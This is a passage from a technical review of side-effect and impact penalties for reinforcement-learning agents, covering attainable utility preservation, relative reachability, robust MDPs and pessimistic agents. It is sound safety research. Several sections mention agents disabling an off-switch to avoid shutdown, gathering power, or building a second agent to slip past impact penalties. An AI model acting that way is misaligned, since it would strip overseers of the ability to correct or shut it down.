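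One reply is to take into account what other people will be able to do after the agent finishes. In *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), an agent that finishes its task receives an extra reward based on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind. A "caring coefficient" sets the weight of that reward. If there is no discounting, Krakovna's reward without a baseline is a special case of this approach in which the agent treats itself as the next user.

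The two versions lead to different behaviour when the next user has different abilities. Alamdari and colleagues compared them in a simulated kitchen. Each cell in the table gives the extra steps the first cook took, followed by the effect on the second cook.

| Scenario | No concern for the future | Counts its own future abilities | Counts the next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, second can't cook | 1, no extra steps | 1, no extra steps |
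| Peanuts | 0, second can't cook | 1, second can't cook | 2, no extra steps |
| Salt | 0, second can't cook | 1, one extra step | 1, no extra steps |
| Cookies | 0, no extra steps | 1, two steps saved | 1, two steps saved |

In the salad scenario, the first cook closes the fridge whether it plans for itself or for the second cook. In the peanut scenario, only the second cook has an allergy, so a first cook that plans for itself just cleans the kitchen, while one that plans for the second cook disinfects it. In the salt scenario, a tall cook that plans for itself puts the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to reach it.

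An earlier version, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), includes an experiment in which two agents work at the same time in a workshop and each needs the only key to finish its job.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
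| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent will return it if its coefficient for caring about the second is just above 1/90. Caring more doesn't always help the group. When one agent acts after the other, a high coefficient makes the first carry extra materials for the second, which lowers their average reward. In another test, an agent that cares a lot about one person's flowerbed gives up 50 in reward to build a fence around it, and a third person then has to take a longer path.

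Whether the agent should count its own abilities or other people's depends on who will act once the goal is known. In the delayed specification game, the agent carries out the goal, so it should count its own attainable utility. If people will pursue their goals themselves, the option value lies in what they could attain, and the agent has to estimate that.

That estimate requires more information than the original game did, because the agent now needs a distribution over other people's goals and a model of what each person can do. In most of the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, the agent knew exactly how the next user would value each state. They acknowledge that a wrong distribution could make the agent harmful, and that different people's rewards may be on different scales. The agent may also put off finishing its task to avoid a penalty for the state it leaves behind. *Being Considerate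 as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to whoever is worst off, but this also requires comparing rewards between people.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid beliefs about people's actual goals altogether. For each goal on a list of possible goals, their AI system estimates the probability that a person with that goal would achieve it, with a discount for delay. It squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm to get the person's power in bits. Ignoring delay, a person in the hub who can choose either room has one bit of power, and a person locked in B has none. Squaring favours reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. When the system combines different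 people's power, it gives more weight to those who have less.

Heitzig and Potham argue that such a system would accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, because both preserve what people can do. They support this with proofs about the formula and an analysis of simplified situations, and leave tests to a companion paper. The system still needs a list of goals and a model of how people act on each one. Every goal on the list counts equally, so the choice of goals acts partly as a prior. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), they warn against treating each single state as a goal, because the measure would then behave badly when someone refines the world model.

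An agent that protects one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in a small grid that also contained a bystander. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, compared with a grid where the assistant moved at random. They tested four kinds of assistant with each of two objectives across 400 random layouts. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination.

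The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, often by freezing them whenever they came near the user. An assistant that maximised the user's influence over future states disempowered the bystander in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already accounted for the bystander's movements.

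Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's influence. Of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers point out that there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should put first.

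## Attainable-utility penalties read as stand-ins for unknown goals

In the delayed specification game, the agent weighs what it can earn now against what it could still achieve once it learns its goal. Three years before Turner and colleagues published that analysis, Turner and two co-authors had proposed a similar-looking penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP compares what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing, and subtracts the difference from the reward. The penalty does not include a belief about goals or a message from a human.

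### The formula and the reason for it

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from a designer who writes a reward function R, watches the agent, corrects R and watches again. They expect mistakes in R, and a correction comes too late if the agent has already broken expensive equipment. Besides R, their agent therefore has a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i and an action ∅ that does nothing. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best return the agent could get for R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i alone. The penalty is

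PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Because of the absolute value, a gain in ability adds to the penalty just as a loss does. SCALE(s) is the sum of Q_i(s, ∅), the total auxiliary value the agent could attain if it did nothing for one step, so doubling every auxiliary reward doesn't change the scaled penalty. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far R might be wrong.

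In the hub example from the previous section, suppose one auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 per step in room B and another gives 1 per step in room C. If the agent stays in the hub for a step, it can still get 8.1 on either function. If it enters B, it can get 9 on the first but 0 on the second. The penalty is 0.9 + 8.1 = 9 and the scale is 16.2, so entering B reduces the agent's reward by about 0.56λ.

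Surprisingly, the auxiliary functions can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the correct one, even if nobody can say what that is. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the correct goal is probably one of them. The argument assumes that the attainable utilities of very different goals tend to rise and fall together. This is an empirical claim, so it needs testing.

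### Tests in small grids

The 2019 paper uses five grid worlds, each lasting at most 20 steps:

- **Options.** The agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good.
- **Damage.** A person paces back and forth across the agent's route.
- **Correction.** The agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch.
- **Offset.** The agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and could then put the vase back.
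- **Interference.** A pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

Each trial used 30 auxiliary functions that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and compared AUP with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes losing the ability to reach states.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
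|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking nine steps ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
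| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The one-step version fails Correction because an agent that ignores the switch now can still disable it at the next step. If a single auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on, and the discount factor is 0.996 as in the paper, disabling the switch changes attainable utility by 1 in a one-step comparison. Compared with actually being shut down, the change is 250. To capture such delayed effects, the full version simulates nine steps, with the agent doing nothing after its first action.

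The penalty weight λ also has an upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

As few as five random functions were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues reason that the attainable utilities of different functions must be related, because otherwise they would have had to draw an enormous number of functions before finding one that resembled the true objective. That seems right for these grids, where trapping a crate closes off a large share of all states and so changes the attainable utility of almost any random function over states. A harm that mattered greatly to the owner but closed off few states would hardly change those utilities.

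### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The worlds have billions of states, and the agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it. Its task is to build or remove certain cells. The green cells are not part of its reward, and they scored side effects by how far the final green pattern differed from what would have grown without the agent.

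Random rewards for individual states would be impractical to learn in worlds this large. The researchers instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the results, which are compared here with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

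| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The agents were evaluated in the worlds where they had trained, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds. As λ rose, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. The results with four and eight auxiliary functions surprised Turner, because adding functions had reduced side effects in the small grids.

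The penalty succeeded in SafeLife with only one auxiliary function, which can't stand in for a range of possible goals. An agent that considered only one reward function possible would have no doubt about its goal, and therefore no option value to protect. The auxiliary function works more as a detector, since its value changes when something large happens nearby.

### The penalty that the game implies

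In the 2022 paper on the delayed specification game, Turner and colleagues rewrite the game's solution so that it resembles AUP. Suppose the human has a constant chance p of stating the goal at each step. By Proposition 3.3, the agent behaves optimally before the message if it maximises

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[ V*_R(s^∅) − V*_R(s) ]

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ. Here R̄ is the mean reward, V*_R is attainable utility, and s^∅ is the state the agent would have reached by now under some fixed default policy. The average runs over the agent's belief about its goal.

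The short proof starts from the reward in Theorem 2.9, subtracts p times the attainable utility under the default policy, and divides by 1 − p. The subtraction doesn't affect which policy is best, because that utility is the same whatever the agent does.

In the hub example, suppose the default is to stay in the hub. Expected attainable utility is 9 there and 7 in room B, so each step in B is worth 0.7 − 2p/(1 − p). This is positive only if p is below 7/27, the same threshold as before. If the default were to walk into room C instead, the values for the hub and B would both rise by 6p/(1 − p), so the agent would make the same choice.

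#### Random functions and a real belief

In the game, a single belief about the goal determines both the mean reward and the value of keeping options open. With AUP, the designer's R replaces the mean reward, and the auxiliary functions come from a separate source. The agent therefore protects abilities that people may never want, and can't tell when giving one up would be worthwhile.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent example, using grids based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has random auxiliary rewards, as in AUP, but is penalized only when its ability to earn them falls. In a grid where a vat blocks the shortest path, the penalty raised the average share of vats left intact from 4% to 99.5%.

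In a second grid, a person is trapped in the vat. The agent without a penalty smashed the vat to take the shortcut, and so freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. The agent with the penalty freed the person in 0.3%. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate term that uses the same random functions to value the trapped person's position, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. An agent with a reasonable belief about its goal wouldn't need the extra term, because it would consider it very likely that people want the person freed, so smashing the vat would have a high mean reward.

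But designers may not be able to supply such a belief. Turner and colleagues see existing penalties as ways to get behaviour that is fairly insensitive to that belief, and hope later theory will clarify the point.

#### The coefficient

The game's coefficient, p/(1 − p), is the odds that the message arrives at a given step. It is 1/9 if the average wait is ten steps and 1 if the average wait is two. AUP's λ has no such interpretation. Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the designer start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful. In the game, the belief represents how wrong the designer's reward might be and p represents how soon a correction will come, whereas a designer who uses AUP has to account for both with λ alone.

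Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the coefficient based on observed harm. After each action, they add η(ℓ − α) to it, where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. The coefficient rises after a harmful action and falls after a safe one. They prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α, provided that doing nothing is always safe. They mainly use this method to let weaker AI models supervise a stronger one.

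They also compared it with a fixed coefficient, in a grid where the agent has to avoid harming eight species whose numbers rise and fall with the seasons. The two agents harmed something in almost the same share of steps, 22.5% with the fixed coefficient and 22.9% with the adjustable one, but the second earned a reward of 70 against 62. In a sample winter run, when there was little to harm, the fixed agent visited 19 cells and the other 36. (The second agent also did more harm in that run, 55 against 19.)

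This gives designers a principled way to choose λ, but it differs from the game's method. It needs a report after each action on whether the action did harm. Such reports provide evidence about the goal that the agent in the game doesn't get before the message, and they arrive only after any harm is done. Overman and Bayati note that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and those are the cases where option value matters most.

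#### The baseline

Any default policy gives the same behaviour in Proposition 3.3, whereas in the 2019 tests the choice of baseline determined whether an agent passed. One reason is the absolute value in AUP's penalty, since adding a constant inside it can change which action has the smaller penalty. The other is that AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state, which depends on the agent's earlier actions. An agent that enters room B incurs AUP's penalty once, on entry, but in the game it gives up 2p/(1 − p) at every step it stays there, because the message could arrive at any step.

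*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the problems with each baseline. Comparing with the starting state encourages the agent to interfere, and comparing with never having acted encourages it to put the rescued vase back. Doing nothing from now on is a poor baseline for a self-driving car entering a bend, because the car would crash.

The game's version avoids the problem with the vase. But if an agent has a uniform belief about its goal, no default policy will stop it from taking the customer's sushi off the belt, because the default cancels out. The baseline that Krakovna and colleagues used prevented this, because the smaller of two attainable utilities doesn't cancel.

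### Why AUP penalises gains

Naiff and Goel place AUP and relative reachability in one family. Each takes the difference between attainable utility under the baseline and attainable utility now, applies a function to it, and sums the results over a set of goals. Relative reachability keeps only the losses, while AUP takes the absolute value. The game's formula fits the same pattern but leaves the difference unchanged, so gains offset losses.

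The table shows what this changes in the hub example. All three measures use the belief from the game, a 70% chance that the goal is B, and a negative number counts against the move. The second row is the earlier case in which an agent in B takes another person's key and can then reach C.

| Move | Game | Losses only | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from the hub into B | −2 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
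| Take the key while in B | +2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

Going into B brings the agent closer to one possible goal and cuts it off from the other. In the game, the small gain offsets part of the large loss. The loss-only measure leaves out the gain, and the absolute measure adds it to the loss. With the game's coefficient, an agent using the absolute measure would wait in the hub whenever p was above 0.17, although the correct threshold is 0.26. At p = 0.2, its expected value would be 5.8 instead of 6.3.

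Option value gives no reason to penalise the second move, because an agent that will learn its goal and then pursue it is more likely to succeed with every extra ability. Turner and colleagues' reason in 2019 was that people must also remain able to correct the agent. If the agent will be shut down unless it acts, hiding in the factory leaves it able to pursue many more goals than it could when switched off, so a loss-only penalty doesn't discourage hiding. A penalty on absolute change does, and the evidence for this is the loss-only agent's failure in Correction.

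So the absolute value limits the agent's power, which partly answers the objection that an agent that values its options will gather power to protect them. But it also penalizes a robot for charging its battery or clearing a blocked corridor, because these actions make the robot able to do more. An agent may also be able to get around the limit. Naiff and Goel cite an argument that an agent can build a second agent to gather power for it, because these measures track only what the first agent can do. An agent can't avoid a penalty on losses this way.

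### A test with 1,000 goals

In 2022, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not derived any existing penalty as a solution of their game, and that the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains were still "more of an art than a science". They instead ran an experiment to test whether an agent with the AUP penalty does better than an ordinary one if someone corrects its goal partway through.

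They used Options and Damage again. Each agent followed the policy it had learned for 10 of the 20 steps, and then received a new goal that neither agent had seen in training. An agent's score for a goal R was

Σ γ^i R(s_i) + γ^10 V*_R(s_10),

where the sum covers steps 0 to 9. This is the reward it had already collected by R's standard, plus the best it could still attain. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary functions and a λ of 0.01, without the scaling term. The table shows its score minus the ordinary agent's.

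| New goal | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random goals: share on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random goals: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random goals: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| The intended goal | 472 | 495 |
| The negation of the intended goal | −2 | −20 |

The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for being at the target and −2 for having caused the side effect. Turner and colleagues say AUP's large advantage under this goal is unsurprising, because they designed it to pass these cases. The negated goal is more informative. It rewards a trapped crate, so by step 10 the AUP agent has missed some reward, but it can still trap the crate. The ordinary agent cannot free a crate once it is trapped. Avoiding the irreversible act therefore loses very little under the negated goal, while it gains a great deal under the intended one.

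The results on random goals give weaker support. With a discount factor of 0.996, a goal with a reward of at most 1 per step can yield a discounted total of at most 250, so the mean advantage in Options is about 6% of the maximum. In Damage, AUP was no better than the ordinary agent on a typical goal, and its mean advantage was positive because it did much better on a minority of goals. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the two worlds differ.

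The test also favoured AUP because the new goals came from the same distribution as the auxiliary functions. This made the random functions a fair sample of what the agent might be asked to do, which they usually are not. Since every state has the same average reward under that distribution, the scores mainly measure how much each agent could still achieve at step 10.

An appendix reports another run without the absolute value. As printed, that formula penalises gains in ability and rewards losses, the reverse of what the game's formula does. It still produced the same behaviour before the correction, and so the same scores. Two small worlds evidently aren't enough to show which treatment of gains and losses is right.

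### Pausing before the irreversible step

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, object to AUP subtracting its penalty from the agent's reward. The agent then takes the penalty into account when it plans, so it avoids any plan that includes a high-impact step. But if the agent will learn more about its goal along the way, it should often start such a plan and stop just before the step that destroys an option.

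Their agent leaves the reward alone and applies the penalty only when it chooses its next action. They define the impact of an action as the expected loss of attainable utility,

Impact(s, a) = E[ max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0) ],

where the average is over the agent's belief about the reward function r. In each state the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a).

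Q(s, a) is the ordinary value of the action, calculated as if the agent could carry on afterwards without any penalty.

A small kitchen environment called Cooking illustrates this. The agent can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. One source of information suggests the owner wants cake and another suggests toast, so the agent should make dough, which it needs for both, and then wait.

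For example, suppose the owner is equally likely to want cake or toast. The right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, each step of delay reduces the value by 0.1, and λ is 2.

| Situation | Action | Ordinary value | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | Make dough | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Flour | Wait | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Dough | Make cake | 5 | 4.95 | −4.9 |
| Dough | Wait | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |

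The agent makes the dough and stops. (Toast scores the same as cake.) If the penalty were part of the reward, making dough and then cake would be worth 4.9 − 9.9 = −5, and the agent would leave the flour in the jar.

The rule determines when the agent pauses but not for how long. If the owner has a constant chance p of answering at each step, waiting with the dough is worth 10 − 0.1/p on average, while choosing now is worth 5, so the agent should wait only if the average wait for an answer is under 50 steps. The action-selection rule makes it wait even if no answer will ever come, because the rule doesn't contain p. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have preferred an agent that plans for what it will learn, but the available methods required a lot of computation and worked only where preserving options wasn't a concern.

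### Where the belief comes from

The rule needs a belief about the reward function, and most of the paper is about how to form that belief from two sources that disagree. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Applying Bayes' rule to both sources fails when at least one is confidently wrong, because every possible reward function then looks very unlikely.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design, which combines behaviour instead of rewards. The method simulates a set of runs, with a randomly chosen share from an agent pursuing the first reward function and the rest from an agent pursuing the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the whole set. Repeating this many times produces a belief over reward functions. They prove that an agent following any reward function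 in that belief earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two original functions.

In the Cooking environment, one reward function gave toast a reward of 1, and the other gave cake a reward that varied from 0.01 to 0.7. An agent that added the two functions always made toast. Agents using Multitask Inverse Reward Design or a variant of it were the least likely to choose toast, and usually made dough and stopped. Sometimes they did nothing, because the inferred reward for dough was negative.

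A belief can also be too broad. When both sources favoured cake, one of the simpler methods gave the reward for cake a normal distribution with a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. That leaves a roughly 22% chance that cake is bad, and the agent never made a cake, so that it could still satisfy an owner who disliked cake.

In another test, one reward function strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both gave pasta a small reward. With Multitask Inverse Reward Design, the agent made dough, which ruled out pasta. The variant allows each reward function to be wrong about each dish separately. With it, the agent kept the flour because the owner might want neither cake nor toast. Either choice can be right, depending on how the designer thinks the two reward functions went wrong.

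## Which kind of uncertainty a penalty stands in for

All the penalties described so far can make an agent hesitate before an irreversible step, so the hesitation alone doesn't show which doubt a penalty covers. Three tests can help to identify it:

- **Dynamics test.** Should the penalty shrink when the agent learns exactly how the world responds to its actions?
- **Goal test.** Should it shrink when the agent learns the true reward function?
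- **Evidence test.** Should it shrink when the agent can expect no further evidence?

Option value disappears when the agent has no chance to learn, but risk aversion remains, as the earlier comparison of lava and gold showed. A penalty that stands in for option value should therefore shrink in the evidence test, while one that expresses risk aversion should not. Both should shrink when the agent resolves the uncertainty behind them.

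A penalty meant for one kind of uncertainty can be useless against the other. Krakovna and colleagues draw a related distinction between side effects and safe exploration, which concerns harmful actions during training. A method that penalises risk can keep a robot from getting trapped or damaged. But a robot that knows how vases break will still break one if its reward function doesn't include vases.

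### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for losing the ability to reach states. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no route. If the agent is in state s_t and would have been in s′_t under the baseline, the penalty is

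d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states. The agent subtracts β times this quantity from its reward.

In the 2018 experiments, a penalty based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state failed to stop it from pushing a box into a corner with any of the three baselines, because the penalty doesn't distinguish between more and less harmful irreversible acts. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both succeeded with all three. When the baseline was the state that would result from doing nothing for the latest step only, agents with either of these penalties also left the sushi alone and didn't put the rescued vase back on the belt.

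In the hub example, the agent can never leave a room once it enters. If it stays in the hub, the reachabilities of the hub, room B and room C are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. If it enters B, they are 0, 1 and 0. The penalty for entering B is therefore (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. The penalty for entering C is the same, although C is much less likely to be the goal. The penalty for entering B stays at 0.63 even if a human announces that B is the goal.

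The coefficient β doesn't represent a belief about the goal either. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values in each grid and kept the one with the best score on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. That is reasonable for comparing penalties, but a designer who is unsure of the goal can't choose β this way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

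### The tests applied

The first word in each cell of the table shows whether the penalty should shrink, given its purpose. The rest of the cell shows whether the penalty shrinks as implemented.

| Penalty | Stands in for | Dynamics test | Goal test | Evidence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility | Unknown goal, to be corrected later | No / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| Relative reachability | Unknown goal, to be corrected later | No / no, and it can grow | Yes / no | Yes / no |
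| Future-task reward | Unknown next task | No / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| Worst-case inverse reward design | Unknown goal, with risk aversion | No / no | Yes / yes | No / no |
| Penalty for uncertain dynamics | Unknown dynamics, with risk aversion | Yes / if the designer shrinks the set of possible errors | No / no | No / no |

As an agent learns the dynamics, a penalty that stands in for uncertainty about goals should become more accurate, which could make it larger or smaller. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests of attainable utility preservation, the agent that passed all five grids planned with a perfect model, so its penalty can't have been standing in for uncertainty about the dynamics. The relative reachability penalty can grow with experience, because the agent in the 2018 implementation starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and each route it discovers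 adds reachability that it could lose.

The goal test shows that designers' interpretations of these penalties don't match what the formulas contain. Even if λ represents the designer's doubt about the reward function, as Turner and colleagues suggest, the designer has to lower λ by hand when that doubt goes away. Overman and Bayati's adjustable coefficient comes closer, since it responds to observed harm. But it responds the same way whether a wrong goal or a wrong model caused the harm, so its size doesn't show which kind of doubt remains.

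The future-task reward could pass the goal test, because it includes a probability for each possible next task. If the agent knew the next task, that task would have a probability of 1, and the agent would protect only what it needed for that task. But Krakovna and colleagues use a uniform distribution over goal states, which rules this out, and they leave it to future work to learn the probabilities from people.

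Worst-case inverse reward design does pass, because its caution comes from disagreement among the reward functions the agent considers possible. When they all agree, the worst case is the true reward, which explains why the cautious robot's losses eventually disappeared in Liampas's simulations.

The delayed specification game provides a standard for the evidence test. Turner and colleagues derive a penalty from it that is proportional to the odds of a message at each step, so the penalty is zero if no message will ever come. The first three penalties in the table contain no such term. The future-task reward includes the chance that the current task ends, but that chance comes from the discount factor and stays the same even if nobody will ever set another task.

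### How worst-case planning separates the two kinds

The last row of the table comes from research on robust MDPs. A robust agent has a nominal model, which is its best guess at the dynamics and the reward function, and an uncertainty set of other models around it. It chooses the policy that does best under the worst model in the set. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that choosing this way is equivalent to planning with the nominal model alone and subtracting a penalty. The form of the penalty depends on which part of the model is uncertain.

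The main case uses ball-shaped sets. In each state, the differences between the true and nominal rewards, one for each action, form a vector whose length ‖·‖ (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most α_r. The errors in the transition probabilities form a vector of length at most α_P. The errors in one state don't restrict those in another.

Let T v(s) be the expected reward in state s plus the discounted value v of the next state, both under the nominal model and the policy π. If only the rewards are uncertain, the worst-case value of π is the function v that maximises the average value of the starting states, subject to

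v(s) ≤ T v(s) − α_r ‖π_s‖

in every state. If the transitions are uncertain too, the condition becomes

v(s) ≤ T v(s) − α_r ‖π_s‖ − γ α_P ‖v‖ ‖π_s‖.

Here π_s lists the probability that the policy chooses each action in state s. For sets of other shapes, a more general function replaces each product, but the reward penalty still depends only on the policy, and the transition penalty depends on both the policy and the value function.

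The length ‖π_s‖ is 1 if the agent always takes the same action in a state, and about 0.71 if it splits its choices evenly between two. The penalty from reward uncertainty is therefore larger for an agent that relies on a single action, because the worst-case errors can all fall on that action. Derman and colleagues show that several standard penalties in reinforcement learning, including the usual one for encouraging random behaviour, correspond to some form of reward uncertainty. But acting randomly doesn't keep options open, since an agent that tosses a coin to choose between rooms B and C will still be locked in one of them.

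The second term appears because the harm from a transition error depends on the value of the state where the agent ends up. If the reward in a state is 0.1 lower than the agent thought, it loses 0.1 per visit regardless of what happens next. If an action has an extra 0.1 chance of leading to the wrong state, the loss is 0.1γ when that state is worth 1 less than the right one, and 10γ when it is worth 100 less. So the agent needs the value function to calculate the penalty, and the penalty in turn lowers the value function. The simulation lemma showed a similar difference between the two kinds of error.

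The ball also includes errors that could never occur, because it doesn't require the altered probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose all 25 squares of a grid are worth 10. Going to the wrong square does no harm, but ‖v‖ is 50, so an agent that always takes the same action still subtracts 50γα_P. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) report in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that later work by Kumar and colleagues allows only valid probabilities, which makes the policies less conservative but takes more computation.

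The method's main practical advantage is speed. In a 5 × 5 grid, using the penalty gave the same values as solving the worst-case problem directly and took a small fraction of the time. The 2023 paper extends the method to neural networks, and the last row below comes from a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

| Calculation | No robustness | With the penalty | Worst case solved directly |
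|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one policy in the grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Find the best policy in the grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| One learning step, pole on a cart | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

The 2023 paper also tests whether the policies still work when the dynamics change. In one test, a simulated rover learns to cross a 10 × 10 grid, where shorter routes carry a higher risk of a crash. Its movements are reliable in training but become increasingly random afterwards. The rover trained with the penalty did about as well as one trained directly on the worst case, and both were less sensitive to the change than an ordinary learner.

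In three simulated physics tasks, the researchers changed properties such as gravity after training. The penalty again made the agents more robust than ordinary ones in most cases, but it made no difference when the pole's mass changed. These tests varied only the dynamics, so they don't show how well the reward term protects an agent whose goal is wrong.

The guarantees for the fast algorithm also require small transition errors. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 25 states, α_P, the bound on these errors, can't exceed about 0.022. Suppose an agent is certain that a door opens from the inside, but the door is locked. The true probability of getting out is 0 instead of 1, and the true probability of staying in the room is 1 instead of 0, so the error has a Euclidean length of about 1.41. The guarantees therefore don't cover the kind of surprise that makes an act irreversible.

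#### Robustness without option value

Neither term rewards the agent for keeping options open so that it can learn. The calculation takes the uncertainty set as given and doesn't account for later observations that might shrink it. As with the mean MDP, a robot that plans this way has no reason to test the bin with a blank sheet.

In the hub example, suppose a robust agent knows the dynamics and its uncertainty set contains two reward functions, one with the goal in B and one with the goal in C. If it enters B, its worst-case return is 0, because the goal might be in C. Its worst-case return is also 0 if it enters C or stays in the hub, so it is indifferent among the three. The hub is valuable only because a message may arrive while the agent can still use it, and the worst-case calculation doesn't include a message.

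### Pessimism about whole world models

Robust MDPs have separate terms for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't separate them, because each of its world models predicts both observations and rewards. The agent ranks the models by their probability given the evidence and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those models.

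Such an agent would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help approaches zero.

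Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ be the true world model and E any event that a computer can recognise within chosen limits on time and memory. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model. The proof uses another model, μ_E, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number c_E is the initial probability of μ_E divided by that of μ.

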